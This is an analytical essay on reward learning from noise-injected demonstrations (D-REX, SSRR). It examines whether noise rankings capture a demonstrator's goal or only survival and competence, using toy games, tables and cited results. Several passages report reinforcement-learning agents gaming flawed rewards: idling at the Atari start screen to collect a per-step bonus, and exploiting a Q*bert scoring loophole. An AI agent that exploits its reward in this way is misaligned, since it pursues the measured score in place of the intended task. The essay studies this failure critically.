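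Agreement along the curve also guarantees little about policies that are not on it, and reinforcement learning will search among those. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, two rewards can avoid conflict only if they order all the policies identically or one of them is constant. If neither condition holds, the learned reward will rank some policy above a better one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves say that an agent is far from guaranteed to encounter a possible conflict.

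### Is more noise always worse?

All of this takes for granted that the noise ranking is correct. Brown and colleagues write that, with high probability, performance falls strictly with each increase in noise, and they refer to a proof in their appendix. The proof starts from β, the probability that the clone takes the optimal action. If there are many possible actions, the noisy clone takes a suboptimal one with probability

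p = 1 − β(1 − ε)

For β = 0.6, that means 400 expected mistakes in 1,000 steps without noise and 550 at ε = 0.25. When there are only |A| actions, the exact formula is

p = (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|

This increases with ε only if β is greater than 1/|A|, so the clone has to choose the optimal action more often than chance.

The analysis assumes that every state has a single optimal action, that β is the same everywhere, and that the states are independent. The noiseless Breakout clone that loses the ball and never launches another violates the independence assumption, because it repeats the same mistake forever and a random action could end the repetition. The number of mistakes also doesn't determine the return, because some mistakes reduce it much more than others.

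Brown and colleagues address mistakes that build on each other with a result that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. For a run of T steps,

J(noisy clone) ≤ J(best policy) + T²p

J has to be a cost here, because the inequality would be trivially true for returns. The inequality sets an upper limit on how much the noisy clone loses. That limit rises with ε, but the actual loss could stay level or even shrink, so the appendix doesn't establish a strict decline. The limit also hardly restricts the loss in long runs. If a step can cost at most 1, a run of 1,000 steps can't lose more than 1,000, but the bound at p = 0.4 is 400,000.

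The claim can fail even for a clone that always acts optimally. Suppose a robot stands in front of a bridge that is ten steps long. It can move in ten directions, one of which leads onto the bridge and then safely along it. If the robot takes any other direction on its first step, it stays on solid ground for the rest of the run, but if it does so once it is on the bridge, it falls. Crossing earns 10 points, falling loses 100 and staying on the ground earns nothing, so the clone always chooses the direction that leads across.

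| Noise level ε | Expected return |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | −52 |
| 0.5 | −55 |
| 1 | −10 |

The completely random robot does much better than the half-random one because nine times out of ten it never gets onto the bridge. The probability of a mistake, 0.9ε, rises steadily with ε, as the analysis predicts.

Most tasks may not be like this. Whether performance declines as noise increases in a given environment is an empirical question, and Brown and colleagues measured it. But even a perfect decline would only show that the true reward fits the noise ranking, and other rewards may fit it too.

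### A game with two tokens

An invented game makes this concrete. An agent has up to 20 steps. At each step it falls with probability 0.1ε, which ends the game, and otherwise it picks up an L token or an R token. It wants L tokens but takes R by mistake 30% of the time. A random action takes either token equally often. The averages are

| Noise level ε | Steps survived | L tokens | R tokens | Share of R |
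|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

All three totals fall as the noise increases. A reward of 1 per L token therefore fits the noise ranking, but so does a reward of 1 per step survived or 1 per R token. The R reward fits only because a longer game leaves time for more mistakes. An agent that optimized it would collect 20 R tokens and no L tokens, which is worse than acting at random.

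The game also shows that noise comparisons rule out far fewer rewards than random ones would. A reward here consists of two weights, one for L and one for R. Multiplying both by the same positive number changes nothing, so only the direction of the pair matters. A single comparison excludes half of the directions. The three noise levels together exclude 52%, and adding infinitely many more would raise this to only 53%. Seven comparisons in random directions would exclude 88% on average.

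The argument of Brown and colleagues holds when the games are cut into snippets of equal length. In five steps without a fall, the agent picks up an average of 1.5 R tokens at ε = 0, 2 at ε = 0.5 and 2.5 at ε = 1. R becomes more common as noise increases, so the feature rule correctly penalizes it. A survival reward gives every snippet the same return, so it no longer explains the ranking. Snippets from a second agent that wanted R and took L by mistake would show the opposite pattern with the same labels.

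The snippets contain no information about falling, however. A reward of −1 per L token and −2 per R token fits them perfectly, and an agent that optimized it would fall as soon as it could. Using the full games and the snippets together would solve this. Every pair of weights that fits both gives L a positive weight and R a lower one, so the best policy is to stay up and take only L. This works because the agent takes L more than half the time. If it took R 60% of the time, noise would make L more common, and a reward fitted to the snippets would value R above L. Hopper is less clear-cut than the token game because its snippets contain some information about survival.

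A more skillful demonstrator solves only part of the problem. If the agent never takes R by mistake, its R totals are 0, 3.0 and 4.0 at the three noise levels. They rise with noise, so the full games now rule out a reward for R alone. The L totals are 20, 9.1 and 4.0, and the steps survived are 20, 12.2 and 7.9 as before. Both fall with noise, so the ordering doesn't distinguish a reward for L from a reward for survival. An agent with a survival reward would stay up for all 20 steps and have no preference between the tokens. If it picked them at random, it would collect 10 L tokens on average instead of 20.

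SSRR (Chen et al.) uses the size of the decline as well as its order, but in this game that helps only a little. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5, the L total completes 68% of its decline and survival completes 65%. SSRR would need a very accurate noise-performance curve to distinguish the two.

An agent can also beat a demonstrator through competence alone. Suppose the demonstrator takes R 30% of the time and falls with probability 0.1 at every step, even without added noise. It collects 5.5 L tokens on average. The agent that learned only to survive collects 10, although its reward contains nothing about L.

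Brown and colleagues ran into a practical version of this in Atari. Their learned reward was often slightly positive just for staying alive, so some agents sat at the start screen almost indefinitely to accumulate it. Adding recordings of an idle player discouraged this.

### Survival is useful for most goals

Survival fits the ranking in the token game because an agent that falls can't collect anything, whichever token is rewarded. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes such situations in general terms. It measures an agent's power in a state by how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end averages 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one averages 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers, and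 more options raise the average further.

The paper applies this to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a state it can never leave, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward therefore avoids immediate death, even though most of these functions look nothing like Pac-Man's score. An agent that plays out of curiosity has the same reason to stay alive as one that tries to finish the game.

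Random actions often lead to falls, crashes and lost lives. If avoiding these helps with most goals, then clean runs will rank above noisy ones under most goals, so fitting the ranking is weak evidence that a reward is the demonstrator's. The ranking may still rule out unusual goals, such as reaching the "game over" screen.

The theorems don't quite prove this, because they concern optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, and a clone is not optimal. They also define "most" by reassigning a reward function's values to the states in every possible way and counting the results equally. People don't choose goals that way, but for the argument about noise, it is enough that the goals they do choose usually require the agent to keep functioning.

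No paper on D-REX or SSRR appears to state this confound between goals and competence in full, although Brown and colleagues clearly considered survival when they tested a survival reward. The argument above is therefore an inference from the structure of the methods. The closest published statement concerns a different problem, how well robots learn by imitation from shaky recordings. *Hierarchical Policy Learning via Spectral Decomposition* (2026) simulated the errors people make when they control a robot remotely, with jitter that grows with the size of the movement and short bursts of correction. The noise mainly affected the fast components of the actions and largely preserved what the paper calls "low-frequency task intent".

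If D-REX's noise worked the same way, the feature rule would backfire because it would ignore the goal, and the learned reward would mostly reflect smoothness. At ε = 1, none of the clone's intent remains, so high noise levels do provide information about that intent. The danger is greatest at low noise levels, where the robot still does roughly what the demonstrator did, but less cleanly.

### Whether known noise separates goals from defects

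The problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised is that an observer knows neither the agent's reward nor its planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior. Experimenters who inject noise know exactly how much they added, so they know some of the planner's defects, but the demonstrator's own defects remain as unknown as before.

Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows the complete policy and the environment, and they prove that this is still not enough to determine what the demonstrator wants. This observer can already calculate what would happen if random actions replaced some of the policy's choices, so the noisy runs provide no further evidence about what the demonstrator wants. D-REX adds the label, which is the claim that the demonstrator would prefer the less noisy run.

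Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, a belief about rewards or rationality that observation alone can't supply. They don't consider such assumptions illegitimate. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, which they say must mean that people share such assumptions. Brown and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann and accept that observations alone can't settle the reward. The useful question is therefore how much this particular assumption rules out.

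Armstrong and Mindermann's own examples provide a test. They describe three degenerate explanations that work for any policy and are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the policy regardless.
- The agent gets 1 point whenever it does what the policy does, and the planner maximizes the immediate reward.
- The agent loses 1 point whenever it does what the policy does, and the planner minimizes the immediate reward.

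A noise ranking excludes the zero reward, as any ranking does. It also excludes the reward that penalizes the policy's own actions, because noisier runs contain fewer of those actions and would score higher under it. For the same reason, it excludes the exact opposite of the true reward whenever the true return falls with noise. This last exclusion is useful because a preference for simple explanations can't distinguish a reward from its opposite, as Armstrong and Mindermann show.

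A reward that gives one point whenever the agent takes the action the policy would choose fits the noise ranking for every policy in every environment, even where noise improves performance, as long as the runs are equally long. In an Atari game with six actions, a run of 1,000 steps would earn 1,000 points on average at ε = 0, 792 at ε = 0.25 and 167 at ε = 1. An agent that optimized this reward would reproduce the clone. SSRR's reward network could represent something close to it, and D-REX's could approximate it from the traces that actions leave in the states. When either method produces an agent that outperforms the demonstrator, the network must have learned something else, though the noise ranking did not require it.

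Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had proved that observing a demonstrator in many environments with different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity about its reward, and Brown and colleagues also suggest that noise injection is an efficient substitute for such observations. Sometimes replacing the agent's action with a random one does change the environment's dynamics. However, Amin and Singh's demonstrator acts optimally in each environment, so the way it adapts to new dynamics gives information about its reward. If one in ten of its actions were random, an optimal robot at the bridge would stay on solid ground, and that choice would reveal how heavily its reward penalizes falling. The clone doesn't provide this information, because it heads for the bridge however much noise the experimenters add.

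## Measurements of how noise degrades performance

D-REX and SSRR both depend on noisier runs being worse, at least on average, which the proof in D-REX's appendix doesn't establish. Both papers tested this by running policies at a range of noise levels and scoring the runs with the true reward. The noise-performance curves mostly slope downward, but they show only averages, whereas D-REX labels individual pairs of runs.

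### The measured curves

Brown and colleagues added noise to clones of partly trained PPO agents in Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games. They plotted the average return at each noise level ε over 5 runs in MuJoCo and 20 in Atari. With little noise, the clones tended to do about as well as the demonstrator, and as ε increased, the return fell to that of a completely random policy. They call the decline "near-monotonic", but don't report how often a noisier run beat a cleaner one. The Atari plots start at ε = 0.01, so they omit the noiseless clones that get stuck and would probably do better with a little noise.

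Chen and colleagues trained agents to convergence on the true reward in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, using the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, DQN and SAC. They then injected noise at 5 evenly spaced levels in Atari and 20 in MuJoCo. The S-shaped curve (sigmoid) that SSRR relies on fitted the results with an average R² of 0.996 and a standard deviation of 0.004. R² is the share of the variation in returns that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX the assumption that each step down the ranking lowers the return by the same amount, which gives a straight line when the noise levels are evenly spaced. Under that assumption, the average R² was 0.812, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

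The Atari results are weak evidence for the sigmoid, because a curve with four adjustable parameters can easily fit five points. The MuJoCo results are a stronger test, with 20 points per curve. But all these agents were well trained, and SSRR assumes the same shape for policies learned from poor demonstrations, whose performance is much closer to random before any noise is added.

### Flat stretches and unreliable labels

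A straight line can fit a curve with an R² of about 0.8 even when the curve is flat for half its length. In the invented sigmoid that illustrated SSRR's targets, the return falls from about 2,500 to 500, with the middle of the drop at ε = 0.3, and hardly changes beyond ε = 0.5. The best straight line through five evenly spaced noise levels on this curve still has an R² of 0.83.

D-REX still treats every difference in noise as a difference in quality. Suppose the returns of individual runs are normally distributed around the curve with a standard deviation of 200. A label is wrong when the noisier run has the higher return.

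| Noise levels compared | Difference in average return | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.25 | 620 | 1% |
| 0.25 and 0.5 | 1,264 | almost none |
| 0.5 and 0.75 | 93 | 37% |
| 0.75 and 1 | 2 | 50% |

Across all ten pairs of these noise levels, about 12.5% of the labels would be wrong. Scores in real games can vary much more relative to their average. Brown and colleagues found that the clone averaged 1,269 in Beam Rider, with a standard deviation of 777, and 1,014 in Q\*bert, with a standard deviation of 721.

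D-REX's 0.3 rule for MuJoCo pairs removes many of the doubtful comparisons. But the rule applies to the difference in noise, not in performance, so how well it works depends on where the curve drops. With the invented curve, only 10 of the 105 remaining pairs have both noise levels at 0.5 or above. If a less stable robot were already no better than random at ε = 0.25, 45 of the 105 pairs would compare runs of about equal quality.

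SSRR gives the runs on a flat stretch nearly equal targets, provided that its initial reward puts the drop in the right place.

### What a lower return can mean

Even a perfectly reliable decline in return wouldn't show what got worse. In Hopper, the return is roughly

T × (1 + v)

where T is the number of steps before the robot falls and v is its average forward speed in meters per second. Suppose that a hopper moves at 1 meter per second for a full run and earns 2,000 points. With noise, it moves just as fast but falls after 100 steps, so it earns 200. The return has dropped by 90% without any change in speed.

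Brown and colleagues used Hopper demonstrations with an average return of 1,029, and they describe the recording used for cloning as 1,000 steps long. A robot that lasted that long without falling would have earned 1,000 points for staying up and only about 29 for moving forward, which corresponds to 23 centimeters in eight seconds. A robot that hopped at 2 meters per second and fell after 343 steps would also have earned 1,029 points, but it would have traveled about 5.5 meters. If the demonstrator stayed up for all 1,000 steps, its clone had almost no forward progress to lose, so nearly all of the decline in the Hopper curve reflects falling.

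Chen and colleagues let Hopper runs continue after a fall, but the return may still depend on how long the robot stays upright. Gymnasium's version history says that before version 5 of Hopper, a bug gave the robot the healthy bonus at every step, even when it was unhealthy. If the bug affected their runs, every run received the same 1,000 points and the curve reflects speed. Otherwise, time spent upright contributes up to 1,000 points.

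HalfCheetah separates survival from progress more clearly. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Half Cheetah*, every run lasts the full 1,000 steps. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus a tenth of the sum of the six squared torques, with no bonus for being upright. Noise can therefore lower the return only by reducing forward speed or increasing the torques.

The torque term matters much more here than in Hopper. Uniformly random torques reduce the return by 0.2 points per step on average, or 200 points per run. A policy that always used full torque would lose 600 points, so noise would improve this part of its return. A robot that did nothing would score about zero.

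These numbers make the HalfCheetah results from D-REX harder to interpret. The demonstrator scored 187.7, but Brown and colleagues report that the clone averaged −115.9, with a standard deviation of 179.8. The clone did worse than a motionless robot and only 84 points better than a random policy with no net movement. If the clone behind the noise-performance curve was similar, the curve covers a small range compared with the scatter of individual runs, and much of that range could come from the torque penalty.

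For trained agents that run fast, the decline in HalfCheetah is better evidence that noise reduces progress toward the goal. But it doesn't separate progress toward the goal from general competence, since random torques slow the robot by disrupting its coordination. A reward network could learn from the loss of coordination, the loss of speed, or both. Neither environment's reward measures smoothness directly, because squared torques measure how hard the joints push, not how abruptly the push changes.

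Plotting the components separately would help and would take little extra work, since Gymnasium's older Hopper documentation already lists the individual reward terms among the simulator's outputs. The total forward reward wouldn't be enough, because it also shrinks when a robot falls early. A useful plot would show average speed while the robot is up, time until it falls, and some measure of jerkiness, each against ε.

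A literature search found no study that measures how noise degrades survival, smoothness and task progress. The closest result is in *Learning Task Space Actions for Bipedal Locomotion* (2020), which reports that adding more noise to a two-legged walking robot's joint commands did not widen the area its feet explored, because the robot fell and the run ended. Stronger noise mainly affected that robot's survival, and this pattern would make a ranking by noise level least informative about the goal.

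### How much random error T-REX tolerates

D-REX fits its reward in the same way as T-REX, so tests of T-REX with corrupted rankings suggest how much wrong labels damage the learned reward. Brown and colleagues put the nine worst Hopper demonstrations in the correct order, repeatedly swapped randomly chosen neighbors, and counted how many of the 36 pairs ended up in the wrong order. Over nine training runs per error level, T-REX performed well with up to about 15% of pairs wrong, or roughly five of the 36.

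On that evidence, D-REX could tolerate the 12.5% rate of wrong labels in the invented example. But the test was fairly mild, because swapping neighbors mostly reverses the order of trajectories of similar quality, and the best demonstration falls below the worst only after many swaps.

The experiments with crowdworkers' rankings suggest that the error rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. In Beam Rider, only 63% of the workers' majority verdicts were correct, but the agent scored 3,457, slightly more than the 3,336 it reached with the correct ranking. In Pong, 80% were correct, but the score fell to −13, from −2 with the correct ranking. In Enduro, 59% were correct, and the agent scored almost nothing, compared with 587 with the correct ranking. Each score comes from the best of three training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Some wrong labels could also do much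 more harm than others.

### Why noise-ranking errors may be systematic

Random label swaps don't consistently favor any feature of behavior. A network can memorize the wrong labels, but no simple reward explains them, and with enough data they tend to cancel out. But when runs are ranked by noise, every error favors the run with less noise, so some simple rewards can explain both the wrong labels and the right ones.

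In the example with 12.5% wrong labels, the true return predicts the other 87.5% correctly. A reward that subtracts a point for every random action would rank a run at ε = 0.75 above one at ε = 1 practically every time, matching the label, even though the two runs are equally bad at the task. Over 1,000 steps, the first contains about 750 random actions, give or take 14, and the second contains 1,000. Where the performance curve is flat, the labels therefore train the network to recognize noise, which D-REX's network could do from the effects of actions on the states.

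The errors can also favor behavior that is worse for the goal, as with the noiseless Breakout clone that never launches another ball. D-REX would label this stuck clone as better if it were compared with a clone that had just enough noise to launch the ball by accident. The network would learn from these pairs that a screen without a moving ball is good. D-REX's minimum noise level for Atari prevents this error, but choosing that level requires knowing about the problem in advance.

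In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested what happens when label errors depend on the behavior being compared. They derived preference labels from the true return, flipped 10% to 40% of them, and used the resulting labels to train simulated robots to walk or run. In the baseline condition, every label had the same chance of being flipped. In eight other conditions, the chance depended on properties such as the size of the torques, the similarity of the two trajectories, or how uncertain the learned reward's predictions were for them. The main experiments used RIME, an algorithm designed to detect and correct wrong labels.

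When 10% of labels were wrong, feature-dependent errors led to a lower average return than uniform errors in 20 of 24 comparisons. They did so in 11 of 24 at an error rate of 20%, 18 at 30% and 16 at 40%. These counts probably overstate the difference somewhat. Each average came from only five training runs, which often varied widely, and Li and colleagues tuned one of the eight conditions separately for each robot and error rate.

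Errors based on torque size are the closest match to a noise ranking, since random actions change the torques directly. At an error rate of 40%, torque-based errors were less harmful than uniform ones for the walking robot (a return of 271 versus 120) but more harmful for HalfCheetah (114 versus 309). Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can sometimes spot systematic errors like these more easily because they share a recognizable feature. D-REX has no step for detecting wrong labels, so it wouldn't get this benefit.

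The results were clearer when errors depended on both torque size and the learned reward's uncertainty. PEBBLE, an algorithm that, like D-REX, doesn't try to correct labels, did worse with these errors than with uniform ones in 91% of comparisons. Its results showed no consistent pattern for most other kinds of error.

Some systematic errors do little harm. Li and colleagues also had a small vision-language model choose the better of two images in CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The model chose wrongly 46% of the time, but the trained agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was spread uniformly. Most of the model's mistakes came when the pole leaned at similar angles in both images, so they gave little false information about which angles are good.

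D-REX's ranking errors may do harm even on a flat stretch of the noise-performance curve, where the runs have almost the same return. A run at ε = 0.75 and one at ε = 1 can differ a great deal in how the robot moves, even if both fail at the task, and the network can attach reward to those differences. It would have very little to learn from two nearly identical images.

Applying these results to noise rankings is an inference, because the simulated teachers made different errors from the ones that noise produces. A direct test would relabel D-REX's pairs with the true return, then flip as many labels at random as the noise ranking gets wrong. If the reward learned from these labels were better than the one learned from the noise ranking, the difference would measure the harm done by the systematic part of the error. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report this comparison.

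## Agents trained on the learned reward, compared with a reward for survival

A reward learned from an imperfect ranking may still train a good agent, and D-REX's rewards usually did. The agents that Brown and colleagues trained beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, as measured by the true reward. In HalfCheetah, the best demonstration scored 187.7 and D-REX scored 972.9. In Hopper, the scores were 1,167.9 and 2,072, though GAIL scored higher, at 2,700.2. The exception was Pong, where D-REX averaged −9.5, compared with 3.7 for the demonstrations and 8.6 for the clone.

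Each figure is the average of 20 runs by the best of three trained agents. If the scores of separately trained agents follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Brown and colleagues don't report how much the three agents' scores differed. They chose the clone and GAIL results the same way, so the selection mainly inflates the agents' scores relative to the demonstrator's.

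The D-REX paper reports an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration on Atari, leaving out Q\*bert. This figure counts Pong as a loss of 168%, but a percentage change means little for a score that can be negative. The average gain across the other five games is 81%. The gains were fairly dependable, since the worst of D-REX's 20 runs beat the best demonstration in five of the seven games.

### The survival test

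Staying alive helps in most Atari games, so an agent rewarded only for survival could achieve such scores. To check this, Brown and colleagues trained agents with the same setup as for D-REX, but with a reward of +1 for every time step. The last column below shows the survival agent's gain over the average demonstration as a share of D-REX's gain.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Survival reward | Share of D-REX's gain |
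|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 | 71% |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.85 | 57% |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 | 75% |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 | 15% |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 | none |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 | none |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 | no gain |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, the survival agent beat the best demonstration without learning anything from the demonstrator. In Breakout, the player has to keep hitting the ball to stay in the game, and nearly every hit sends it back toward the bricks, so surviving longer tends to raise the score. In games like this, outperforming the demonstrator is weak evidence that the learned reward captured the goal.

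In Enduro and Seaquest, however, a player can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing. Doing anything else earned the survival agent no extra reward, and it scored almost nothing. D-REX learned to play both games, so its reward can't have been just a constant bonus for each step.

Brown and colleagues conclude that D-REX also rewards behavior that follows the demonstrator's intention. But a reward could vary from state to state and still be about survival. For example, the reward in Beam Rider could be 0.9 when no missile is close and 0.1 just before a hit. An agent that maximizes this reward will try to stay alive, as it would with a constant reward, but it finds out about danger before it loses a life instead of afterward. It may therefore learn to survive faster within the 50 million frames of training. This faster learning alone could explain D-REX's lead over the survival agent,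 which was 29% in Beam Rider and 38% in Breakout. In Seaquest, the learned reward was lowest just before a shark hit the submarine, which would fit a reward for safety as well as one for points.

A better baseline for these games would be a reward trained only to predict how soon the player will next lose a life. If D-REX still did better, the difference would have to come from something other than avoiding danger.

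A survival reward is poorly suited to Pong because the game ends when one side reaches 21 points. An agent rewarded for survival should avoid winning as well as losing. D-REX did even worse than the survival agent, losing 21 to 0 in its worst run. Its learned reward may have favored long, undecided games, as T-REX's did in Pong, but the scores can't confirm this.

### How the learned reward came to pay for idling

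Brown and colleagues had a specific reason for running the survival test. To keep the Atari rewards on a manageable scale, they passed the network's output x through a sigmoid function before PPO received it:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The result is always between 0 and 1. An output of −2 becomes 0.12, an output of 0 becomes 0.5, and an output of 2 becomes 0.88. The agent therefore receives a positive reward at every step, even in states for which the network gives a very low output.

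This can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose that it can either idle forever in states with an output of 0, or play well for 50 steps in states with an output of 2 and then lose the game. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are

| Choice | Without the sigmoid | With the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Idle forever | 0 | 50 |
| Play well for 50 steps, then lose | 79 | 35 |

The ranking doesn't determine which column is right. When two snippets are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both returns equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't establish whether the reward for an ordinary step should be positive or negative. In a game that can end early, that sign determines whether the agent tries to prolong play. The sigmoid makes the reward positive at every step, which favors prolonging play whatever the demonstrator wanted.

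In the MuJoCo tasks, Brown and colleagues instead normalized the rewards with a running mean and standard deviation. Rewards could then be negative, so the agents had no automatic bonus for each step.

The example matches what happened in Atari, where some agents stayed at the start screen. No-op demonstrations, which are recordings of an idle player, discouraged this. There were four per game, each 500 steps long. Ranking them last lowers the network's output for idle screens. At an output of −5, idling forever is worth 0.67, far less than 50 steps of good play.

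Brown and colleagues defend the recordings by arguing that doing nothing is usually worse than trying, though they note that doing nothing may be best in extremely risky situations.

The no-op demonstrations also complicate the comparison with the survival agent, because they gave D-REX explicit examples of idling as bad play. The survival agent had no such examples, and it failed completely in Enduro and Seaquest, the two games where idling is safe. D-REX's success in those games could therefore come from the noise ranking, the no-op demonstrations or both. The noise ranking probably contributed, since a car driven at random in Enduro makes little progress. One could separate the two effects by running D-REX on these games without the no-op demonstrations, or by giving the survival agent its +1 only when the screen doesn't match an idle one, but Brown and colleagues report neither experiment.

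### The Q\*bert loophole

D-REX's most striking score, 22,543.8 in Q\*bert, is more than 26 times the best demonstration's score. Brown and colleagues explain that the agent exploited a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points, but they don't say what the loophole is.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) reports one candidate, a bug discovered while training agents with evolution strategies, a method that randomly changes a network's weights and keeps the changes that score best. When the bug was triggered, the game stopped advancing to the next round, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to almost a million. The agent couldn't trigger it reliably, and 22 of its 30 test games ended with low scores. D-REX's average is far below a million, so its agent either found a different loophole or made only limited use of this one.

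The demonstrator's scores were too low for it to have used such a trick much, so the noise ranking could not have singled the trick out as a goal, and the learned reward may not have included it. A trick that produces nearly infinite points presumably also keeps the game going, so an agent rewarded for survival could find it while exploring. The survival agent's score of 17,073.75 fits this explanation, although Brown and colleagues don't say whether it used the same loophole.

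The loophole serves the demonstrator's goal if that goal was to get the highest possible score, but not if it was to play Q\*bert as the designers intended. These experiments use the game score as the true reward, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

### High scores without a learned goal

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had already tested an agent that had no information about the goal. Their paper, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined GAIL, whose reward depends on the discriminator's output D. A common version of this reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. They fixed D at 0.5 for every state and action, so every step gave the same reward of 0.69, and they used no demonstrations. The agent still scored about 1,000 points in Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score and more than a behavioral clone's.

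A hopper that stays up for a full run without moving forward would also earn about 1,000. Chen and colleagues argue that the robot can neither stand still nor hop backward, so a survival reward would teach it to hop forward. The score fits either account, because a hopper that moves forward for part of the run and then falls can also earn 1,000. Brown and colleagues didn't run their survival test on Hopper, but D-REX scored twice as high there, and at most 1,000 of those points can come from staying up. At least 1,072 came from forward speed, so the robot covered at least 8.6 meters on average. Scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

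A reward that is always positive can also prevent an agent from finishing a task. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from a start state to a middle state and then to the goal, where the run ends. An agent that returns to the start once before finishing collects about 37% more reward than the expert, even though the step back gives no reward. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 expert trajectories. Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state after a run ends, instead of treating it as zero.

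Unlike agents trained on a survival reward, the agents in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) received no signal that the game had ended. They didn't receive the game score either. Their reward was the error in predicting the next screen, so they looked for events that they couldn't yet predict. They scored higher than random play in 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the program represented the screens.

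As the ball destroys bricks in Breakout, the pattern of those remaining grows more complicated, so continued play is interesting to a curious agent. Losing brings back the familiar full wall, so the agent tries to stay alive. Burda and colleagues also mention that a reward of +1 per step is enough for a high score in Breakout, and Brown and colleagues' test later confirmed this. In a version of Pong where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that they broke the emulator.

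Beating random play is much easier than beating a demonstrator, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curiosity did worse than random play. But the study suggests that game designers arrange their games so that exploring and making progress tend to go together, which may explain why goals and general competence are hard to separate in Atari.

### What later studies changed

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned the problem into a diagnostic test with two small tasks. In both, an agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or end the run early. Every step adds 1 point in the first task and subtracts 1 point in the second. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task but did worse than random in the second, while a third showed the opposite pattern. A high score in either task alone would therefore have shown only whether an implementation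 favored long or short runs.

Two other studies trace this bias to the form of the reward. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes how positive rewards encourage agents to loop or make tiny movements near the demonstrated states. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends rewards that can be positive or negative, but D-REX's sigmoid produces only positive ones.

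The documentation for imitation, a software library for these methods, recommends testing reward learning only on runs of fixed length, because a rule for ending runs already contains information about the task. In a standard pole-balancing task, for instance, the agent needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, the library doesn't allow several algorithms to be trained on runs of varying length. According to the documentation, the remedy from Kostrikov and colleagues leaves the information in place and lets all algorithms exploit it equally.

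This problem is worse for some tasks than others, even among similar robots. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that purely positive rewards were sufficient for Hopper but not for Walker, a two-legged robot that also has to stay upright. Good Hopper scores are therefore especially weak evidence of a well-learned reward.

A similar warning came from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and D-REX's first author, Brown, replaced the true rewards in standard datasets with a constant or with zeros.

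| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |

They concluded that a high score in many of these tasks doesn't indicate a good learned reward. For their main comparisons, they kept only tasks, such as the mazes, where the uninformative rewards led to substantially lower scores.

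In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that even random or negated rewards often produced good policies, and that the hoppers trained on them stayed up longer. They attribute this to cautious algorithms, which avoid situations the dataset doesn't cover, and to biased data, in which recordings of failures usually stop early, so staying within the data for a long time means not failing.

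That mechanism doesn't apply to D-REX's final agents, which explore for themselves. In HalfCheetah, an offline agent with a constant reward runs well because the dataset already contains good running, whereas a PPO agent with a constant reward would have nothing to learn from. But the control that Li, Misra and colleagues recommend, training on deliberately wrong rewards, would also be useful for D-REX. Experimenters could learn a reward from shuffled noise labels while keeping the sigmoid and the no-op demonstrations. The resulting scores would measure how much the rest of the procedure achieves without the noise ranking.

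### Runs that cannot end early

HalfCheetah meets the later standard because all its runs last 1,000 steps. A survival reward gives every policy the same return, so it can't explain why D-REX scored five times as much as the demonstrator. A reward for smooth movement alone can't explain it either, because a robot could maximize that reward by standing still, which scores about zero. The trained robot averaged at least 0.97 meters per second, so its reward must have favored forward speed or something that produces it, such as vigorous, well-coordinated strides.

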